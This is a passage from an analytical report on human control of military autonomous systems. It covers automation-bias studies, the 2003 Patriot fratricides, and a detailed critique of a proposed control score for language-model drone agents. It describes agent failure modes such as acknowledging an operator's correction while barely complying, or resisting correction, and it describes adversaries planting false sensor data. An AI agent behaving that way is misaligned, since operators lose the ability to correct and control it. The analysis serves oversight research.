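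*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of how changes in swarm size affect operators. Thirty-four online volunteers watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm shrank slightly, they tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when it had been that size all along, as though some of the strain had carried over. When it grew slightly, the opposite happened. These workload differences mostly disappeared when the swarm changed by eight or more drones, but accuracy dropped after a large increase.

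These effects were modest, the volunteers were not trained operators, and software could easily report a lost drone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an operator recovers as soon as she has fewer vehicles to supervise. Hunt and colleagues also point out that the number of robots a person can supervise varies so much with the task and the display that no universal limit makes sense. A force would have to measure the limit for each system.

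### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Experiments have mostly tested the first mistake.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may make people more willing to defer to it. However,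 these percentages combine responses to right and wrong advice, so they don't show how often people deferred by mistake.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separated the two by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the rounds where the algorithm was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

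That is encouraging, but it may not be an effect of military training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is generally sensible, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A supplier that exaggerated its test results could mislead the same cadets.

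The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45% of rounds, but this probably does not indicate widespread distrust. The advice was right in roughly half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258, and the study counts 229 of these as rejections because the cadet did not switch answers. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so in most of the 229 they had probably given the correct answer already and had nothing to change.

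Neither experiment tested whether people do nothing when no alert comes, as happened at Dhahran in 1991. That kind of mistake depends largely on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, which tends to fade during a long shift. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a weapon makes ten attacks a day and chooses the wrong target once in 200 attacks, it will make an error about once every 20 days, so its supervisor can go 19 days with little reason to check the next choice carefully.

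Too many alerts can also wear down an operator's attention. If most of a monitor's alarms are false, as with the image monitor described earlier, an operator who dismissed every alarm would usually be right.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriots also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Two of these eleven targets were therefore friendly.

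The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery itself. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado that should have identified it as friendly. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed their procedures and fired in what they believed was self-defence. A faulty transponder explains why the battery did not recognise the Tornado as friendly, but not why the software classified it as a missile or why the procedures let the crew fire on that basis.

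The Defense Science Board looked for causes beyond the single aircraft and found three main weaknesses, though it warned that the data were often too limited to establish exactly what went wrong. The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software.

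The Patriot's designers expected missiles to arrive in large numbers, and trusting the software made sense for that kind of war. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while nine enemy missiles arrived, a ratio the board puts at 4,000 friendly flights per missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made five million observations and mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million, they would make five such errors. The Army had taught crews to trust the system, but under those conditions a crew's most valuable skill is doubting it.

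The second loss happened after the Army had tried to put people back in control. An April 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes it, drawing on a 2017 history of the Patriot published by the think tank CNAS. After the Tornado loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a deliberate human step. Then a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The safeguard required a human action, but the director either did not know that his order would let the system fire or forgot under pressure.

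In between, a battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not shoot it down, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. Congress later demanded test results showing that the Army's fixes worked, and yearly updates until the Army had solved the problem. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which it recognised would require new software, displays and training as well as a new rule.

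### Lavender and the seconds per target

The best-known dispute about human review concerns Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

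Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers spent only seconds on each name was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. If so, commanders made the main decision before any reviewer saw a name. But the two accounts are compatible. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level gets a longer list with more errors, which leaves reviewers less time for each name. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could approve 180 names in an hour, and if one in ten were wrong, 18 of those approvals would be errors.

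To settle the dispute, outsiders would need records, not just statements by officers and spokesmen. The records would have to show how long each review took, what the reviewer's screen showed, how many names reviewers rejected and how many of the rejected names were errors.

### Does supervision turn into rubber-stamping?

ARI argues that human supervision of autonomous weapons breaks down in realistic combat, because people under time pressure trust the machine more and have less chance to check it, so they "approve rather than decide". ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defensive systems that must act without delay.

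The argument is strong when time is short. The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, and the time budget above shows that even 30 seconds can be too little for two alerts. But the proposed remedy is weak by the paper's own reasoning. ARI says that an operator cannot understand a recommendation and override it in engagements of ten seconds or less, yet it proposes a minimum of five seconds. It defends this as the lower end of what might work, because people need about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation and keep improving it until about seven. One of its two sources for these figures is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who have to see where the other cars are. A weapon's supervisor may have a harder task, such as working out whether a truck belongs to an army.

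A legal minimum waiting time would also have to specify when the wait starts. A stop order takes five seconds to reach the hypothetical harbour gun described earlier. If the law made the gun wait five seconds after showing a target, the supervisor would have to send the order the instant the target appeared. The exemption for urgent defensive systems could also cover the Patriot, the source of much of the evidence for the proposal.

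A clearer display could help considerably. If it cut the decision from 12 s to 8 s, the margin for one alert would double to 8 s, and the operator could handle a second simultaneous alert just in time. However, a large red "hostile" label may speed up decisions because it gives the operator nothing to disagree with. Checking the machine's output takes time, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs make people do it for themselves.

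The West Point results give some support to training, although even the cadets followed about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice, in a quiet test with no lives at risk. The Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the system. The value of training depends on whether crews practise with a machine that makes mistakes, including mistakes for which it raises no alert.

Giving each person fewer vehicles is the most reliable remedy, because fewer alerts then arrive at the same time, whatever the operator's skill. OFFSET provides slight evidence for this. On the last day, two commanders split the town between them, and although they had more vehicles than on any other shift, the one whose workload was recorded was never overloaded. But the software had not been designed for two commanders, and its log did not record which of them had given each order.

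Armed forces buy this technology partly to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. A force that has reduced its staff this much will be reluctant to add many people back for more careful review.

The remaining option is to make more of the decisions before launch, when people have hours instead of seconds. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues that no system is fully autonomous, because people set the bounds within which it works, and that these bounds make human control possible. His example is the last-resort gun that protects a warship from incoming missiles. Operators set the range of speeds and approach angles that count as a threat, switch the gun on and watch it. Schraagen notes a weakness in this arrangement: the gun will destroy a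 friendly aircraft that fits the settings.

Limits set before launch can reduce the number of alerts a supervisor has to judge, but they cannot replace her, because nobody can set an exclusion zone in advance around an ambulance that sets out later. Suppose a smaller area and a shorter target list mean that each of the 20 drones selects a target once an hour instead of once every ten minutes. The chance that another alert follows too soon after a given one then falls from about 22% to about 4%, slightly less than with five drones and no such limits.

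## Combining measures of human control into one score

Takeover time, workload and override rate each describe one part of a supervisor's control over a system. A commander with eight drones in the air has little time to compare these measures, so a single number would help if it were accurate. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score that runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). Software would recalculate it throughout a mission.

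Sahoo designed the score for military agents that run on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. An agent takes an order in ordinary language, makes its own plan and carries it out with software tools, for example by moving a sensor or sending a report. Sahoo rightly argues that human control can weaken and recover within a single mission, although public debate often treats it as something a system either has or lacks. For example, jamming may cut off a supervisor's control for ten minutes and then stop.

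### Six ways to lose control of an agent

Sahoo describes six failures. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | An agent with orders to "watch the crossing" also follows vehicles that leave it |
| Correction absorption | An agent acknowledges an order to leave a target but barely changes its plan |
| Belief resistance | An agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's correction |
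| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo |
| State divergence | After hours alone, an agent is no longer doing what its operator thinks |
| Cascade severance | One drone's odd behaviour makes the others more defensive, until none accepts corrections |

According to Sahoo, four of these have no equivalent in traditional automation, and the other two, commitment irreversibility and state divergence, have only weak ones. Sahoo probably overstates how new they are. The Patriot did not interpret language, but the "ready" order of 2003 still had an effect that the director who gave it did not intend. With a language model, the same order may also have different effects on different days.

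### The six measures and the minimum rule

Each failure has its own measure, on a scale where 1 is best.

1. Interpretive alignment: n₁ = 1 − average d. Before deployment, operators write test instructions and record what each one means. Testers give them to the agent, sometimes along with false reports that an enemy might plant. For each instruction, d is the difference between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation, from 0 to 1.
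2. Correction impact: n₂ = min(CIR ÷ target, 1). The correction impact ratio, CIR, is the actual change in behaviour after a correction divided by the intended change.
3. Epistemic alignment: n₃ = max(1 − EDI ÷ EDI_max, 0). EDI is the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's in any assessment that the system monitors. If the agent is 90% sure that a truck carries weapons and the operator is 50% sure, the gap is 0.4.
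4. Remaining irreversibility budget: n₄ = max(1 − I_C ÷ I_B, 0). Every action has a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for authorising a weapon's release. I_C is the running total and I_B is the budget that the commander sets.
5. Synchronisation freshness: n₅ = max(1 − SF ÷ SF_max, 0). SF is the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's summary of its state and plans.
6. Swarm coherence: n₆ is the share of agents that responded correctly to the latest probe and are following their last confirmed orders. A probe is a small, harmless order, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, which the agent should not be able to distinguish from a routine command.

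The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

It determines how much the agents may do.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only; irreversibility budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Agents only protect themselves or hold position; a person authorises each action |
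| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents return to base, hold position or power down |

Software outside the agent enforces these limits by removing the agent's tools, so the agent cannot plan around them. This is sensible for the same reason that a Simplex design keeps its monitor separate from the complex controller.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and the commander confirms their state every 15 minutes.

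| Minute | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

The mission starts at the normal level. At minute 23, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data that suggest a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones report high confidence in a target that the commander has not endorsed, and the score falls to 0.64, which moves the mission to the elevated level. She orders more frequent checkpoints and sends the three drones a probe.

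At minute 28 she orders all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so its correction impact ratio is 0.4. Epistemic alignment drops to 0.58, which lowers the score. Software now limits all eight drones to reversible actions and freezes their budgets.

Five minutes later the commander resets part of the third drone's model of the situation. The conclusions it drew from the false data return to a neutral starting point, and the drone rebuilds them from sources she has verified. An audit flags the bad source for every drone. The score rises to 0.71, which relaxes some of the restrictions. At minute 45 she completes a scheduled checkpoint, the score reaches 0.86 and the drones return to normal operation. Because the score had fallen below 0.6, a review must follow the mission.

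The scenario gives one good reason to use the minimum. At minute 28 the average of the six measures is 0.78, which would have hidden the most serious weakness. But Sahoo invented the mission and all its figures, so the example can show only whether the rules are consistent with each other, and it shows that they are inconsistent in several places.

### Errors in the worked example

Correction impact has no consistent scale. At minute 28, Sahoo divides the ratio of 0.4 by 0.6, the minimum for a moderate correction, and gets 0.67. But at the start, a ratio of 0.92 gives a measure of 0.92, so the divisor is apparently 1.0. If it were also 1.0 at minute 28, the measure and the score would both be 0.40, at the boundary of the level where the drones are allowed to do almost nothing without authorisation.

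Sahoo also says the minimum reflects the compound effect of belief resistance and correction absorption at minute 28, but it cannot, because it depends only on the lowest measure. If correction impact had stayed at 0.90, the score would still have been 0.58. The third drone's failure to follow the order would by itself have produced a score of 0.67, and the drones would have stayed at the elevated level. Multiplying the six measures would reflect both failures, giving 0.20, compared with 0.27 if correction impact had stayed at 0.90. But a product also penalises small shortfalls heavily, since six measures of 0.9 multiply to 0.53.

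The irreversibility budget causes a bigger problem. A score of 0.86 at minute 45 requires every measure to be at least 0.86, but the remaining budget was 0.71 at minute 33. It could rise only if the commander replenished it, which Sahoo's rules allow but the scenario doesn't mention.

The rules also prevent a drone from using much of its budget unless the commander steps in. Once the drone has spent more than 2.0 of its 5.0, the measure drops below 0.6 and software freezes the budget. The commander's dashboard would not warn her that the budget was low until the drone had spent more than 3.5.

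Swarm coherence stays at 1.0 throughout the scenario, although one drone in eight is not following its orders at minute 28. The value at that point should be 7/8, or about 0.88, by Sahoo's definition. Correcting it would not change the combined score, but the error suggests that nobody ran the formulas on the scenario.

Synchronisation freshness depends heavily on SF_max, for which Sahoo gives no value. With checkpoints every 15 minutes, SF_max must be at least 75 minutes to keep freshness from falling below 0.8 between checkpoints. If it were 30 minutes, the drones would enter the restricted level 12 minutes after each checkpoint even if nothing was wrong. The scenario's figures are inconsistent. If the last checkpoint before the deception was at minute 15, they imply an SF_max of about 53 minutes at minute 23 and 65 minutes at minute 28.

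### Problems with the measures themselves

A designer could correct the arithmetic fairly easily. It would be harder to make sure that the six measures describe control.

Interpretive alignment comes from tests before deployment, so it should stay constant in flight. But in the scenario it moves between 0.95 and 0.91, and Sahoo does not explain how anyone would measure the change. The score is also an average, so an agent that interprets 95 of 100 test instructions perfectly and the other five completely wrongly gets 0.95, even if one of the five is the order to abort. Evaluators would judge the agent's interpretation from its actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Written reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight in general, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the British government institute's tests of new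 models.

Measuring epistemic alignment requires asking the operator how confident she is in every monitored assessment. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* describes something similar, done with people who played a game alongside an AI agent.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) tested each player's awareness of the situation once a minute, with 48 questions in all. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but a commander who had to give ten confidence figures every five minutes, at four seconds each, would spend about 13% of her time on them. Asking less often would leave old figures in the score after she had changed her mind.

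This measure also rises with agreement, whether or not the agreement is justified, so an operator with strong automation bias would score very well. If the commander had believed in the false target at minute 23, her confidence would have matched the drones', epistemic alignment would have been close to 1, and the score would have been 0.85, its normal level, even though the deception had succeeded.

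Correction impact changes only when somebody corrects the agent. At minute 23 it was still 0.90, five minutes before the third drone failed to carry out most of an order. Probes help, but an agent that passes 20 out of 20 probes could still fail up to about one in seven, at 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that the agent responds to a trivial order the same way as to an important one.

The ratio also compares the sizes of two changes but not their directions. If a drone turns its camera 60 degrees left after an order to turn it 60 degrees right, the ratio is 1 despite the serious error. Sahoo's rules allow a drone to refuse an order because of a hard-coded safety limit, but the ratio is then 0, even though the refusal may have prevented a serious error.

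Taking the lowest of six imperfect measurements also pulls the score down. Suppose the true value of every measure is 0.85, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. At least one measurement will fall below 0.8 about 65% of the time, so a swarm under good control would spend most of the mission at the elevated level.

Sahoo offers no evidence for placing the limits at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and acknowledges that the measures need calibration. Sahoo also notes that an enemy could lower the score on purpose, for example with strange data, so that software restricts the drones. Sahoo suggests keeping the limits secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. This would make manipulation harder, but would also make it harder for a commander to predict when her drones will lose their tools.

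### NATO's dimensions of human control

Boardman and McNeish, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, start from the person rather than the agent in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Drawing on a NATO research group, they describe six dimensions of human control: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

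The Control Quality Score does not measure the time available to decide. The hypothetical harbour gun described earlier fires before a stop order can reach it. If the gun carried out every order it received, reported constantly and had a large irreversibility budget, its score could still be close to 1. NATO's list includes "time to decide", so an assessor who worked through it would find the problem.

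Boardman and McNeish also give example requirements that a buyer could set for a supplier, with the numbers left blank. A system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act, and each project has to supply the figure and a test. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but a careless project could fill in whatever its system already achieves. It would be better to base the figure on the measured performance of operators, including their slow decisions as well as the average.

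Boardman and McNeish point out that limits set beforehand may be the only feasible form of control when nobody can supervise a system in real time. The Control Quality Score does not count such limits. If a drone loses its link for longer than SF_max, synchronisation freshness falls to zero, and so does the score, however tightly the commander has confined the drone. Software would then put the drone into the safe state, so an enemy could stop the drones by jamming them for long enough.

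The score also assumes a single operator. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, a December 2025 report from NATO's research organisation (STO), distinguishes control by one person from control shared by several. *Team Metrics* (2024), which concerns several people controlling several drones, calls for measures that cover the whole team. Sahoo's formula doesn't specify whose confidence to compare with the agent's if two commanders disagree about a target.

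### Meaningful human control and hazard analysis

Lawyers and philosophers have also listed what control requires. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) lists five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering means matching the weapon and its settings to the target, and context control means choosing or limiting the surroundings in which the weapon operates. A commander does much of the weaponeering and context control before launch.

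Philosophers often use two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and can answer for those actions. A high Control Quality Score is some evidence of tracking, because it suggests that agents respond to orders. But they could respond perfectly to an unlawful order, and no part of the score identifies who gave it.

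These lists do not show engineers how control could fail in a particular system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is better suited to that, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt it to AI. Analysts work through four steps:

1. They name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
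2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. They list unsafe control actions, such as an order that nobody gives or one that arrives too late.
4. They work out how each could happen, whether through the controller, the equipment that carries out its commands, the process under control or the sensors.

At the river crossing, the loss might be an attack on civilians, and the hazard might be a drone that passes on a false target. The diagram would show whether several drones depend on one sensor source. The list of unsafe actions would include a correction that arrives after a drone has sent the target's position to an artillery battery. The score would not reveal that danger in advance, because correction impact measures how much an agent changes its behaviour, not whether it does so in time.

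Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can cause harm even when every AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to. STPA produces a list of dangers rather than a number, so it cannot trigger restrictions during a mission, but it could help designers decide what a score should include. The 2025 adaptation does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, so analysts would have to extend it for a swarm.

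Davidovic (2026) is more pessimistic in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* She argues that language-model agents in intelligence analysis and battle management pose a "potentially unmitigable risk" to human judgment over the use of force. If an agent chooses and summarises the reports a commander reads, a small gap between its confidence and the commander's shows very little about human control, because the commander may be unable to form an independent view. Sahoo's proposal assumes that the commander has other sources, as she does at minute 33, when she rebuilds a drone's conclusions from data she has verified.

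### An experiment to validate a score

A valid score would predict whether a person can change what the agents do before they cause harm. Nobody has shown that the Control Quality Score does this, and the field has no accepted alternative. After a 2024 symposium on meaningful human control, NATO STO was still calling for "robust evaluation metrics".

Researchers could test the score in a simulator, with trained operators supervising eight drones that run real language-model agents. Some sessions would include false sensor data, a slow link or an agent that absorbs corrections, and others would have no fault. In some of the sessions with false data, the operator would receive the same false data as the drones. Software would calculate the score without displaying it or using it to restrict the drones, since either could change the outcome. At random moments a drone would begin a harmful action,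 and the researchers would record whether the operator stopped it in time. They could then check how often operators succeeded at each level of the score, using half the operators to set the limits and the other half to test those limits.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends tests with real participants for systems close to deployment, because cheaper substitutes cannot establish full validity. These tests would need about 200 attempts at each level, or 1,000 for all five, to distinguish a success rate of 90% at one level from 80% at the next. In practice they would need more, because attempts by the same operator tend to be similar.

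The score should also predict success better than simpler measures, such as the margin in the operator's time budget or a short quiz on what the agent would do in a given situation. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* used a three-question quiz of this kind. If either measure predicted success as well as the score, a force would have little reason to collect six measures and interrupt its commanders for their confidence figures.

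A second experiment could switch on the display and the automatic restrictions for half the teams, then compare the two groups on harm prevented, missions completed and workload. An opposing team should try to push the score below 0.6 while the operator has good control, and to keep it above 0.8 while she is being deceived. If the opposing team often kept the score high during deception, a commander who relied on it would probably be worse off than one who never saw it.

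## Measuring effectiveness in operation

A well-controlled weapon can still be ineffective, so to learn whether a fielded system is effective, a force has to compare what the system did with what was actually there.

### Six measures and who can observe them

| Measure | Definition | Who can observe it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct detections ÷ all detections | Analysts, after checking the detected objects; minutes to months |
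| Recall | Targets detected ÷ targets present | Nobody during the mission; analysts may estimate it later from other intelligence |
| Wrong-engagement rate | Attacks on the wrong object or person ÷ all attacks | Investigators, once they know what the weapon hit; sometimes never |
| Mission success | Missions that achieved their stated aim ÷ missions started | The commander, often within a day |
| Availability | Hours the system was ready ÷ hours the force needed it | Maintenance crews, immediately |
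| Time from detection to action | Time from first detection to an attack or a decision not to attack | Anyone with the event log, immediately |

Suppose an enemy has hidden 50 missile launchers in an area. A unit's software reports 40 launchers, of which 30 are real, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Operators and onboard checks reject half of the reports. The unit attacks the other 20 objects, one of which is a milk tanker. The wrong-engagement rate is 5%, although 25% of the original reports were false, because the checks removed nine of the ten false reports. They also removed 11 real launchers, so the unit attacked only 19 of the 50.

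On the day, the unit knows only that it received 40 reports and made 20 attacks. It may learn a week later that it attacked a milk tanker, and only after the war, if at all, that it failed to detect 20 launchers. Availability and speed are much easier to measure, so they tend to fill a commander's dashboard, but a unit can score well on both while attacking civilian vehicles.

A mission success rate depends on how the force defines success. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones per success at a 12% rate and 1.3 at 75%. But success can mean arriving within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and CSIS notes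 that the drones' precision is not very high. A drone that meets this definition may be accurate enough to use against a fuel depot in a field but not against a truck parked beside a clinic.

### Rare failures

A force that has made 300 engagements without a wrong one may want to report an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the engagements are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

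(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1% this is about 4.9%, so a weapon that attacks the wrong object once in 100 times would still produce a clean record about one time in 20. The 300 engagements therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence. A handy approximation for any clean record of n engagements is:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

A force needs about 3,000 engagements without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,700 engagements in total.

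A unit that makes 40 attacks a day would take 75 days to reach 3,000. If engineers update the recognition model every two weeks, no version makes more than 560 attacks, and the limit stays at about 0.5%. They can argue that the earlier record still applies after a small update, but somebody has to test that claim.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently, which is often untrue for drones that share software and orders. Suppose the 300 engagements came from 30 missions, each with ten drones working from the same target list. If a mistake in the list would mislead all ten, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%.

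### Missing outcomes

A weapon's error rate is hard to measure because often nobody finds out what it hit. Suppose a force makes 200 strikes and verifies the outcomes of 120, finding that 6 were wrong. The error rate among verified strikes is 6 ÷ 120, or 5%. The true rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 3% (6 ÷ 200), if all 80 unverified strikes were right, to 43% (86 ÷ 200), if all 80 were wrong.

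There are good reasons to doubt that the error rate is close to 5%, as it would be if the 80 unverified strikes resembled the 120 verified ones. Fog, jamming, distance and the lack of a second drone watching can all leave a strike unverified, and they also make mistakes more likely. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), a drone pilot says his regiment's missions 10 to 15 km behind Russian lines don't count because nobody can confirm the results.

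The force can narrow the range by following up a random sample of the unverified strikes. Suppose it investigates 20 of the 80, establishes what happened in each and finds two errors. The best estimate is then eight errors among the 80. Adding the six already found among the verified strikes gives 14 in 200, or 7%. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, but that range is much narrower than 3% to 43%. The sample has to be random because analysts who choose the 20 easiest cases are likely to get the same 5% error rate as in the verified strikes.

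It would be better to choose the sample before the strikes, for example by assigning an extra observation drone to one mission in ten at random. Commanders will resist, because they want those drones where the fighting is.

### Published figures for Maven

Outsiders rarely get the numbers they would need to judge the effectiveness of systems such as Maven, the American targeting software. Much of what is public about Maven comes from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to a review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in 2017 and mistook trees for people in Afghanistan the next year. Lawfare reports that during a live raid the software once detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, although more than half of its detections were wrong at that stage. Software with such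 poor precision can still help an analyst who checks its output.

Later figures are better but depend heavily on location. The models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These numbers are hard to compare because a "success rate" could mean precision or recall.

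Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, somebody has to reject 1,000 false detections in an area of 100 square kilometres. Maven's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, can't be calculated from this figure alone because it also depends on how many real targets the area held, just as the share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how many real problems occur.

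The latest figures are about speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software helped the United States strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) told Manson that large language models had made targeting another five times faster, enough to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. If a 20-person Maven team like the one described earlier reviewed 5,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, each target would get just under two minutes of one person's time.

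CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staff numbers and includes no error rate. The claim may still be right, since the software removes a lot of clerical work. Maven's founding director recalled that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The other descriptions come from interested parties. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes detection "with high accuracy", and NGA was responsible for producing the image-recognition models. Palantir, the company behind the software, claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for over two years, which measures adoption rather than effectiveness.

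Results from Iran are no clearer. The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, while The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A strike on the first day hit an elementary school, and Iranian media reported that it killed 175 people, mostly children. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, think it increasingly certain that a language model inside Maven identified the school as a target. That claim is disputed, and the headline of one of the two articles they cite for it suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. Both governments had reasons to present the results in their own favor, and neither account gives the number of strikes that anyone checked on the ground.

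Küsters and Conradie argue that precision means little if the number and speed of targets eliminate the time people need to catch errors. A rise in the number of attacks can also outweigh a real gain in accuracy. If a force attacks 100 targets a day and 5% are wrong, it makes five wrong attacks. If new software cuts the error rate to 2% but raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day, the force makes 20 wrong attacks. Each attack is less likely to be wrong, but the people living nearby face four times as many wrong attacks, and a report that gave only the error rate would miss this increase.

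### Ukraine's points for filmed strikes

Ukraine publishes far more. Since August 2024, its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, has awarded military units points for strikes confirmed on video. Units exchange the points for drones and other equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. People pilot most of the drones, so the totals do not measure autonomous weapons, but *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025) reports that the scheme has also begun to reward strikes that use AI guidance. The scheme is the best available test of what happens when an armed force rewards units according to a metric.

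The attacking drone films its approach, and usually a second drone films the result. The unit submits its claim by uploading the footage to Delta, the forces' battlefield software. Specialists at Brave1, a government technology agency, then check the footage. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) says that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts said they classify targets as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points.

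| Period | Confirmed hits, all targets | Russian troops killed or seriously wounded |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 819,737 | nearly 240,000 |
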